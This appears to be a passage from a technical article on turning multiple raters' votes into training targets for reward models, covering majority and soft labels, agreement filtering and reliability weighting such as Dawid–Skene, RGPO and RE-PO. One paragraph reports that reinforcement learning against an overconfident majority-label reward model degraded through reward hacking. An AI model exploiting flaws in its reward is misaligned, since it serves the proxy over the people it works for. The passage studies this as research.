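When several raters have judged an item, the developer has to turn their votes into a training target. Suppose five raters compare responses A and B on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour A. They answer 2, 1, 1, −2 and −3, so three prefer A and two prefer B. The usual methods give these results:

| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
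| Majority label | A | A is better |
| Mean | −0.2 | B is slightly better |
| Median | 1 | A is slightly better |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest vote | 0 | A tie |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 60% of raters prefer A |
| Separate examples | A, A, A, B, B | Five training pairs |

The mean favours B because the two raters who prefer B gave stronger ratings. The difference in strength is useful information if "much better" means the same thing to everyone. If some raters tend to use the ends of the scale whatever they are rating, they get extra influence.

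If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean is the most precise way to combine scores. The median of five scores is then only as precise as the mean of about 3.5 scores, and the trimmed mean is as precise as the mean of about 4.4. But both protect against careless answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, one rater who presses the wrong key can move the mean of five scores by up to 1.2 points, but can move the median no further than the next score above or below it among the five. However, the median of an odd number of whole-number scores is always a whole number, so many responses tie.

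### Soft labels and separate votes

Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising cross-entropy, which charges the model −ln(p) whenever an outcome occurs to which it gave probability p. If p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A, the five votes give these losses:

five separate examples: −3 ln(p) − 2 ln(1 − p)

one soft label: −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The first loss is exactly five times the second, so both are lowest at p = 0.6, where A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the majority label, the loss is −ln(p), which keeps falling as p approaches 1. This item therefore pushes the two scores apart without limit, just as it would if all five raters had chosen A.

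The factor of five matters only when items have different numbers of votes. Treating each vote as a separate example gives an item with five votes five times the weight of an item with one. If a project assigns extra raters to disputed items, those items count for more in training. Soft labels weight all items equally, unless the developer multiplies each item's loss by its number of votes, which makes the two methods identical.

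Even with the same loss, the order in which the model sees the votes may matter. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images in ten classes, with about 50 human labels per image. They trained one network on soft labels and another on a single vote per image, redrawn on each pass through the data. The cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the full set of human labels was nearly equal, at 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for single votes. Majority labels gave a much worse 0.728.

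With only five labels per image, redrawing single votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.560 against 0.586). A soft label based on five votes is imprecise. If 60% of the pool prefers A, the share in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and a network that sees the same wrong share 200 times can memorise it. Each setting had five training runs, so the advantage of single votes is tentative.

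### What a majority label costs

*How many labelers do you have?*, which Cheng, Asi and Duchi revised in October 2026, works out how much a model loses when it learns from majority labels. Their theory describes each item by a list of features, x, and assumes that all raters judge by the same weights, θ. A rater answers yes with this probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x))

Here θ·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If x is the difference between the features of two responses, the model is the Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Each of the n items gets independent votes from m raters.

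The theory compares two estimates of θ, one from all n × m votes and one from the n majority labels. Both use logistic regression, the standard method for fitting this formula. An estimate can be wrong about the direction of θ or its length. The direction, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, determines which response the model predicts will win. The length determines how confident its predictions are.

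Cheng and colleagues prove that, for a large number of items with normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m if the developer keeps all m votes on each item, but only in proportion to 1/√m if the developer keeps just the majority label. So going from 4 raters per item to 16 cuts the variance to a quarter with all the votes and to about half with majority labels.

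A majority label is informative only if the vote could have gone either way. When the number of raters, m, is large, the majority is almost certain unless the pool's split is within about 1/√m of even. Only about 1/√m of the items are that close. On the rest, a pool in which 70% of raters favour A nearly always produces the same label as one in which 90% do.

With small panels, the information lost by keeping only the majority label depends heavily on how clear the items are. Fisher information is a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity, here the share of the rater pool that prefers A. By this measure, when the pool is almost evenly divided, the majority label from five raters carries as much information as about 3.5 separate votes. That falls to 2.7 votes when 70% prefer A and to only 0.6 when 90% do. At 90%, the majority of five favours A 99% of the time, so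 the label is little help in telling a share of 90% from one of 95%.

Cheng and colleagues find that majority labels work nearly as well as the full votes when most items are near an even split, and that the gap grows as items get easier. If nearly all items are easy, some set of weights may fit the majority labels perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable. Preference data usually contain many close pairs and few votes per pair, so using majority labels is likely to lose a moderate amount of precision.

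### Overconfidence

Majority labels also make the model overconfident, because it learns how often the majority of a panel prefers A, which is more often than a single rater does:

| Share of the pool that prefers A | Majority of 5 prefers A | Majority of 25 prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

The gap between the scores for the 60% item should be 0.41, but a model that learned the figures in the table would have a gap of 0.77 with panels of 5 and 1.70 with panels of 25. Cheng and colleagues prove that the fitted weights become too large by a factor that grows like √m. Their equations imply a factor of about 0.9√m for large panels and normally distributed features.

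Under the earlier formula, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × gap). When the penalty on drift from the original model is weak (β = 10), a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a gap of 1.70 multiplies them by more than 20 million.

If all the gaps are too large by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same, and the developer can compensate with a stronger penalty. But the right correction is hard to find from the majority labels, because Cheng and colleagues prove that these labels don't determine the length of θ unless the developer also knows the number of raters and the exact formula linking θ·x to their votes. A single correction also fails if some items had three raters and others had 25, because the gaps are then too large by different factors.

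### When the model of the raters is wrong

Keeping every vote works best if the formula describes the raters correctly. Suppose 30% of all votes are random clicks, split evenly between A and B. The share of votes for A then can't rise above 85%, however obvious the choice, but the logistic formula predicts a share near 100% for the most obvious pairs. Adding raters makes the observed shares more precise but doesn't correct this mismatch.

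Cheng and colleagues show that in such cases, if the estimate uses all the votes, the variance of the direction stops falling as m grows, and only more items can reduce it. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling like 1/√m. Random clicks pull the shares towards 50% but not past it, so with enough raters the majority label stays the same. Majority voting is therefore more robust when a developer can't model the raters well. The developer can also keep all the votes and try to estimate each rater's reliability, which restores the 1/m rate if the estimates are good.

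This robustness is narrow, because the theory assumes that all raters use the same weights θ and differ only in how reliably they apply them. The theory does not cover raters who want different things.

The experiments in *How many labelers do you have?* mostly support keeping the votes. In the first, 39 crowdworkers had each labelled 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird. Models trained on all the votes made fewer errors and gave better probabilities than models trained on majority labels. The two methods differed little on the full CIFAR-10H set, because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, but keeping the votes helped on the 441 images where at most 90% of raters agreed.

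In a third experiment, which used simulated raters, the model given all the votes beat majority voting and two methods that estimate raters' reliability. The simulated raters followed the formula that the model assumed, and this match favours keeping the votes. All three experiments fitted simple models to features from an existing neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

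### When combining first helps

Another theory assumes that each item has a correct label, which raters sometimes get wrong. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compare training on separate labels with combining them first. Combining removes errors, while separate labels provide more training examples. They conclude that separate labels are better when raters make many errors or each item has few raters, and that combining is better when raters are accurate or each item has many of them.

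For two possible labels, their condition for preferring separate labels is:

α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

Here α is the amount by which combining lowers the error rate, η is the factor by which separate labels enlarge the effective sample, N is the number of items, and δ is the accepted risk that the result does not hold. If each of three raters is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so α is 0.096. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 35.2% of the time and α is 0.048, so combining removes fewer errors when the raters are poor.

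However, the right-hand side shrinks as the data set grows. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.039, which is already below both values of α. The left-hand side is never smaller than α, so the condition, taken literally, favours combining in both examples. But it compares upper limits on the error, which may be far from the actual errors, so the experiments are a better guide.

On images with simulated mistakes, Wei and colleagues found, as expected, that combined labels overtook separate labels as raters became more accurate or more numerous. The results with real raters are weaker. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image and about 18% errors, separate labels gave an accuracy of 89.8% and majority labels 89.5%. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate labels, but the p-value they report is 0.71, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10H, where raters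 made fewer errors, majority labels gave significantly higher accuracy, for example 81.7% against 80.8% with 49 labels per image.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the opposite on the same images: soft labels gave an accuracy of 86.9% and majority labels 85.7%. The two projects trained different networks in different ways, and the gap is about one percentage point in either direction. The choice of label had a much larger effect on the networks' probabilities. With majority labels, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for soft labels.

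*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found a similar trade-off when training models to recognise emotions in text. Models trained on hard labels, which don't record vote proportions, had a better F1 score, a measure of correct yes-or-no decisions (0.616 against 0.589). Those trained on soft labels matched the raters' vote shares better. The study's hard labels marked an emotion as present if any rater had chosen it, so the comparison is only weak evidence about majority voting.

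Hard labels have a clearer advantage when the answer is a matter of fact. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) concerns reward models that check each step of a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a language model continue from it eight times, then recorded either the proportion of continuations that succeeded or a hard yes-or-no label. The two kinds of label did about equally well on the raw data, but yes-or-no labels did much better after the researchers filtered the data for consensus. A correct step is still correct if the model makes a mistake later, so labelling it 5/8 because three continuations failed introduces an error.

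### Evidence from reward models

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on preference data with both kinds of label. The table shows results on two of their four data sets for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench and PPE-P are benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the preferred response. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

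| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, soft → majority | Brier score, soft → majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% → 75.9% | 0.209 → 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% → 57.1% | 0.236 → 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% → 77.7% | 0.169 → 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% → 60.3% | 0.267 → 0.285 |

Soft labels were better in three of the four rows, and majority labels were clearly better in the first row. As the theory predicts, majority labels produced larger gaps between scores.

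When the researchers used the reward models trained on MultiPref only to pick the best of several finished responses, both kinds of label worked about equally well. In reinforcement learning, the model trained with majority labels soon deteriorated, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, where a model exploits mistakes in its reward. Overconfidence would explain the difference, because picking the best response depends only on the ranking, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the deterioration. A larger reward model scored the final quality in these tests, so people might have judged it differently.

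### Filtering by agreement

Some developers go further than majority voting and drop the items on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because the raters reached no consensus. Filtering makes agreement on the remaining items look better, but its effect on the reward model is more important.

The earlier example of a pool in which 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones shows the effect. If three random raters judge each pair, the developer can train on all the votes, on majority labels, or only on the unanimous pairs:

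| Training labels | Labels favouring long answers | Fitted gap in favour of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 30% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 22% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 7% | 2.54 |

If the 30% are mistakes, filtering succeeds, cutting the error rate from 30% to 7% while discarding 63% of the pairs. If they are a minority's real preference, filtering removes most of that preference from the data. Repeat judgements can help the developer tell which case applies.

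Filtering also changes the mix of items. Three raters all agree on 86% of pairs where 95% of the pool prefers the same response, but only 28% of pairs where 60% does. The remaining pairs are mostly obvious choices, from which a reward model can learn little about subtle differences in quality.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early experiment on this question in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. From comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, a deliberate mix, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

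They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for two of the four qualities that the experts rated:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that high agreement teaches a model about different qualities than mixed agreement does, but they also note that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed one. These two sets gave correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 for factual consistency, so which 2,000 pairs were chosen may matter as much as the level of agreement. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, which makes the choice of a winner arbitrary. A soft label of 0.5 would have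 taught the model that the two summaries were about equally good.

Developers still filter by agreement on subjective tasks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training chatbot characters for social conversation, including teaching them when to generate an image without being asked. The developers kept only examples where reviewers agreed that an image was appropriate at that point and that the prompt for it captured the conversation. This filter keeps clear examples but removes those where people differ about whether they want an image.

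Developers can also use agreement to correct labels without dropping the items. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the developers used two reward models to check existing preference labels, and kept or reversed labels according to the models' joint judgement. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When a single older reward model was the filter, they agreed with 69% and 57%. Reversing labels based on a weak model's judgement would thus have added many errors. Even the higher figures are averages that don't show whether the people who disagreed had made a mistake or had a different preference.

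### Choosing a training target

For preferences about tone, length or style, soft labels or separate votes are the best default. They need no data beyond the votes already collected, and they teach the reward model more realistic gaps between rewards. Developers should deliberately choose whether to weight every item equally or every vote equally. If they must use majority labels, they should collect the same number of votes for every item and tune the penalty in reinforcement learning afterwards.

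For factual questions, a majority label from several careful raters is reasonable, especially if many votes are careless in ways that are hard to model. A close vote is a reason to have an expert check the answer rather than drop the item, because these are the questions on which the reward model most needs improvement.

The mean is a good default for combining scores, and the trimmed mean is a sensible compromise if occasional wild answers are a problem. Developers who filter data should look for evidence of carelessness, such as failed control questions, before treating disagreement as an error. They should also keep contested items in the test set and report results on them separately, because a test with only unanimous pairs makes a reward model look more accurate than it will be in use.

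Whatever the target, the developer should store each vote with an identifier for the rater. The developer can calculate a majority label or a mean from the votes later, but can't recover the votes from the label. Identifiers also allow analyses that vote shares don't, such as modelling each rater separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can label the same phrase hateful in one text and harmless in a similar one if different panels judge them, even when every rater is consistent. They trained models to predict each rater's own labels, and these matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels on seven tasks of detecting hate speech and emotions. Their data sets identified raters only by anonymous codes, so a developer can keep this information without storing anyone's name.

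## Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Majority labels, soft labels and plain averages count every rater equally. When some raters are much more accurate than others, a developer can get better labels by giving the more accurate raters' votes more weight. If the developer knows how accurate each rater is, a short calculation gives the best weights. Usually the developer doesn't know this and has to estimate it from the same votes that need combining.

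### Weights for known accuracies

Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. Rater 1 prefers response A, and the other two prefer B. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first figure is four times the second, so if A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 0.80.

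A weighted vote gives the same result if each rater's weight is the log-odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. Adding the weight for A and subtracting the two for B leaves about 1.4, so the odds in favour of A are e^1.4, or about 4 to 1. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors. The proof assumes that both answers are equally likely to be correct before the raters judge them, and that raters err independently. Only independence is a serious restriction, because a developer can easily estimate how common each answer is.

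With these three raters, the weighted vote always follows rater 1 and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using rater 1 alone. In the weighted vote, it takes six raters at 60%, all voting the same way, to outvote one at 90%. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

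Berend and Kontorovich also show that the error rate of the weighted vote falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × w over the panel grows. A rater at 90% adds 0.88 to this sum and a rater at 60% adds 0.04, so by this measure it takes about 22 raters at 60% to match one at 90%.

### Estimating accuracy from a few known answers

The direct way to estimate accuracy is to mix in control questions, which are items whose answers the developer already knows. If there are only a few, the log-odds formula can give a rater far too much weight. A rater who answers ten out of ten correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, and would decide every item alone. But a rater who is right only 80% of the time has an 11% chance of answering all ten correctly.

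For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus ½. It is proportional to the log-odds near 50% and never exceeds ½, but this cap prevents it from making full use of an outstanding rater. Five raters who are each 60% accurate would outvote one who is 99% accurate, whereas the log-odds rule would require twelve.

Another remedy is to put a prior on each rater's reliability. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotions, uses a Beta(10, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.83. With simple counts of right and wrong answers, this prior is equivalent to adding 12 earlier answers, 10 of them right. The rater with ten out of ten then gets an estimated reliability of 20/22, or 0.91, and a finite weight of 2.3.

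### Estimating accuracy from agreement

How often raters agree can show how accurate they are, even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each rater is equally accurate on both. If a rater is correct with probability p, let s = 2p − 1, so that s is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. If raters 1 and 2 err independently and agree with probability a, then 2a − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

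In the example, rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52%. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and rater 1's accuracy is 90%.

The equation has a second solution, s₁ = −0.8, in which rater 1 is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Agreement rates can't rule this out, so the developer has to assume that most raters are better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data when raters are weak. Raters 2 and 3 would have to rate about 2,500 of the same items for their 52% agreement to be two standard errors above 50%.

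### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It uses all the votes at once and describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each verdict for each true answer. A rater who checks responses for safety might have this one:

| True answer | Rater votes "safe" | Rater votes "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 |
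| Unsafe | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An "unsafe" vote from this rater is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the response is unsafe by 0.60/0.05 = 12. A "safe" vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 0.95/0.40 = 2.4, so a single weight for the rater couldn't represent both votes accurately.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

1. For each item, set the starting probability of each answer to its share of the votes.
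2. Update the raters. The entry for true answer t and verdict k is the sum of the probabilities of t over the items on which the rater voted k, divided by the same sum over all the rater's items. Also update the overall frequency of t, which is its average probability over all items.
3. Update the items. The probability of answer t is proportional to its overall frequency multiplied, for each rater of the item, by the matrix entry for t and the verdict that rater gave.
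4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round for six pairs of responses and three raters:

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Starting probability of A | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 5 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 6 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.06 |

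The starting probabilities of A add up to 3. Rater 1 voted A on pairs 1, 2 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 2.33, so this rater's estimated chance of recognising A is 2.33/3 = 0.78. Rater 2 gets the same figure. Rater 3 voted A on pairs 1, 4 and 5, which gives 1.67/3 = 0.56. The table is balanced, so each rater's figure for recognising B is the same as for A.

For pair 2, the votes were A, A and B. The probability of these votes is 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.44 = 0.27 if A is the true answer and 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.56 = 0.03 if B is. The probability of A therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.91. In the second round, the reliability estimates rise to 0.92 for raters 1 and 2 and fall to 0.37 for rater 3. They eventually converge to 1.00 for the first two and 0.33 for the third.

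Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) notes that the algorithm finds only a local optimum. Different starting values can lead to different answers, including one with the labels swapped, in which most raters are wrong. Control questions help prevent this. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled videos, the researchers fixed the answers for a trusted subset throughout the calculation and based each crowdworker's starting matrix on that worker's errors on the subset.

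### How much weighting can gain

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, tested the Dawid–Skene algorithm on simulated raters. Five were experts (85% to 97% accurate), five were mediocre (58% to 72%) and two were poor (35% to 50%). With three to seven votes on each of 1,500 items, Dawid–Skene was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two worst raters. When raters missed one kind of answer more often than the other, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

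These conditions favoured weighting because the raters differed widely, every item had a true answer, and each rater cast between 375 and 875 votes. The gain also depends on how the labels are used. In simulations from *STABLEVAL* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, majority voting gave much less accurate scores than Dawid–Skene in noisy conditions, but every method still ranked the agents with more than 98.8% accuracy. Weighting improved the ranking mainly when the agents were close in quality.

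### Difficulty and sharpness

Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items with the same true answer. GLAD, a later model that Jin and colleagues describe, adds a difficulty d for each item to the skill e of each rater:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−skill / e^d))

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 61% of the time at a difficulty of 1.5. An error on a hard item therefore lowers the rater's estimated skill less than an error on an easy one.

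For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for difficulty, because close scores make a pair hard to judge. Liu and colleagues describe a version with a sharpness β for each rater:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

If A's score is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, one with β = 1 73% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 55% of the time. Doubling every β and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1.

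A single β per rater can be too crude, since a programmer may judge code reliably and poems almost at random. Liu and colleagues cite work that lets β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. A rater who clicks at random will have a β near zero, but so will a careful rater whose tastes are unrelated to the fitted scores.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds reliability estimates into preference training with a method called RGPO. RGPO first runs Dawid–Skene on the votes, with three possible verdicts for each pair: A, B or a tie. It then drops the pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie and trains on the inferred winners of the rest, giving a pair more weight when reliable raters agree about it. By the published formula, this weight ranges only from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous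 vote, so reliability affects training mostly through the inferred labels.

RGPO was tested on two datasets, MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and HelpSteer2, with 11,824 pairs. It was added to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO, to train two language models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

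On MultiPref, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate of the Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, where the Qwen model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

RGPO improved the score in 32 of 36 comparisons, but only 15 of the improvements were statistically significant, and 10 of those involved SimPO. All four declines were on Qwen, including a fall from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard with DPO. Some of the large gains only partly made up for losses caused by training without RGPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut the Llama model's uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the model's win rate before training.

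Huang and colleagues also removed each part of RGPO in turn. The table shows the results for Llama and DPO on MultiPref:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without low-confidence votes | 36.1% | 45.2% |

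The inferred labels seem to provide most of the gain. But Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177. Training became 19% faster, almost exactly the share of pairs removed. Part of the gain in quality might also come from dropping disputed pairs, regardless of who judged them. The comparison with filtering out low-confidence votes doesn't rule this out, because that filter removed only 4% of the votes. A stricter test would drop an equal number of closely split pairs without estimating any rater's reliability.

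The HelpSteer2 results provide even weaker evidence about individual raters, because the data set doesn't identify them. Huang and colleagues instead treated the first vote listed for every item as coming from one rater, the second vote as coming from another, and so on. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across these positions. But positions after the third exist only for items that received extra votes, so the range may reflect differences between items as much as differences between raters.

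### RE-PO

RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, introduced, estimates one reliability η for each rater while the language model is training. For each vote, it calculates the probability c that the vote is correct:

c = η × m / (η × m + (1 − η) × (1 − m))

Here m is the probability, according to the model in training, that the rater's chosen response is the better one. This is the log-odds rule with two voters, the rater and the model. If η is 0.9 and m is 0.2, c is 0.69, so training still mostly favours the response the rater chose. If m is 0.05, c falls to 0.32, and training mostly favours the response the rater rejected. Each rater's new η is the average c over their votes.

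On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gains were similar with a second AI judge.

Other results in the same paper suggest that estimating each rater's reliability separately may contribute little to these gains. The largest improvement with DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral, came on data without rater identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all votes as coming from one rater. RE-PO can only have helped there by discounting individual votes that looked wrong. The improvement also depended on the starting value of η and the speed of its updates. Changing either one reduced the gain from 7.0 points to between 1.6 and 4.9. A run on MultiPref with a single η for all raters would show how much the separate reliabilities contribute.

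Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, and the method might then fail to correct the data.

### The assumption of one true answer

Dawid–Skene, RGPO and RE-PO all assume that each pair has one true preference, which raters report with more or less error. A group with consistently different preferences then looks like a group of poor raters.

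In the pool where 70% of raters always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones, Dawid–Skene would infer that the short answer is always right, the majority is 100% accurate and the minority is 0% accurate. It would then count each minority vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one. Soft labels would average 0.70 in favour of short answers, but Dawid–Skene's labels would be close to 1 for every pair.

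The effect is less extreme when groups differ only on some items, but it can still reverse results. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 95% for majority raters and 80% for minority raters, because the minority has different preferences on some topics. If three minority raters and two majority raters happen to judge a pair on such a topic, the majority raters' votes have a total weight of 2 × 2.94 = 5.9 and the minority raters' votes 3 × 1.39 = 4.2. The majority raters' choice therefore wins despite having fewer votes, with an estimated probability of 0.85.

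Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured the problem by simulating 150 raters in two groups, with 80% in the majority, and collecting five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene, continued to recover the majority's views but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's.

Huang and colleagues reply that the true preference in their model is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" but is a statistical summary of conflicting votes. This is a fair defence of the inferred label, since any method that trains one model on disputed pairs has to summarise them somehow, but a weaker defence of the reliability scores. If the label only summarises the pool's opinion, a low score means that a rater disagrees with that opinion, which is not in itself a reason to discount the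 rater's other votes.

The benchmarks can't settle this either, because an AI judge with one set of preferences scored both methods, and a model that served the minority worse could still win more often. RE-PO also compares raters with the model being trained, which adds a further difficulty. Cao and colleagues report that raters who consistently disagreed with the model's evolving preferences received clearly lower reliabilities. These raters may have included both careless people and people who wanted something different.

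### Telling poor raters from dissenting ones

Control questions are the clearest check, provided that their answers don't depend on taste. Jin and colleagues give the example of asking whether a photograph shows a person in fashionable clothes. People can reasonably disagree about fashion, but everyone should answer no if the photograph contains no person. A rater who passes such questions but has a low Dawid–Skene score is probably attentive but has different preferences. With 50 control questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to separate careful raters from those who guess.

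The developer can also compare low-scoring raters with one another. Two raters who guess between two responses agree about half the time, while two members of a consistent minority agree much more often. High agreement could also mean the raters copied each other, so this check works best with control questions.

A developer who knows which groups may differ can estimate reliability within each group. The NUTMEG model gives every item a separate true label for each group and compares raters only with their own group's label. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model called MACE. NUTMEG also recovered the majority's views almost as well as the standard methods.

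The minority's labels remained less accurate, because few minority raters saw each item. With 20% of raters in the minority and five votes per item, about a third of items have no minority vote. NUTMEG also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer when paying attention, so a minority within a group can still look unreliable.

### How reliability estimates fail

Estimates based on few votes are unstable. A rater who is right on 14 of 20 items has an estimated accuracy of 70%, with a standard error of 10 points, so a weight anywhere from 0.41 to 1.39 is plausible. The problem is worse for confusion matrices, which have six free entries for three verdicts and twenty for five. Huang and colleagues found that the MultiPref raters with scores below 0.4 were mainly those who had judged very few pairs. Jin and colleagues describe methods that group similar raters and pull each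 one's matrix towards the group's. A simpler option is to estimate a single accuracy per rater, with a prior.

Copying causes a different error. In the six-pair table, raters 1 and 2 always agreed, and the algorithm estimated that both were perfect and that rater 3 was worse than chance. The votes would look the same if rater 2 had copied rater 1 and rater 3 were the best of the three. Shared misconceptions and the correlated errors of similar AI judges have the same effect. More items won't correct the mistake, because the model treats every copied vote as independent confirmation.

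Some production systems update weights by a simpler rule, but the weights can drift until they have no effect. Beskorovainyi tested a rule in which every rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted verdict and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. A mediocre rater who agrees 65% of the time gains 0.03 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about 33 items. An expert reaches it sooner, but in the simulation both types ended with a median weight of 2. With three votes per item, even the two worst raters had a median of 1.9, and the weighted vote was no more accurate than a plain majority.

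The production version of that rule also counts the trained classifier's output as a vote. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors, and suggests limiting its weight and having only people rate a fixed share of items. The simulation did not test either safeguard.

### Why the estimates need overlap and random assignment

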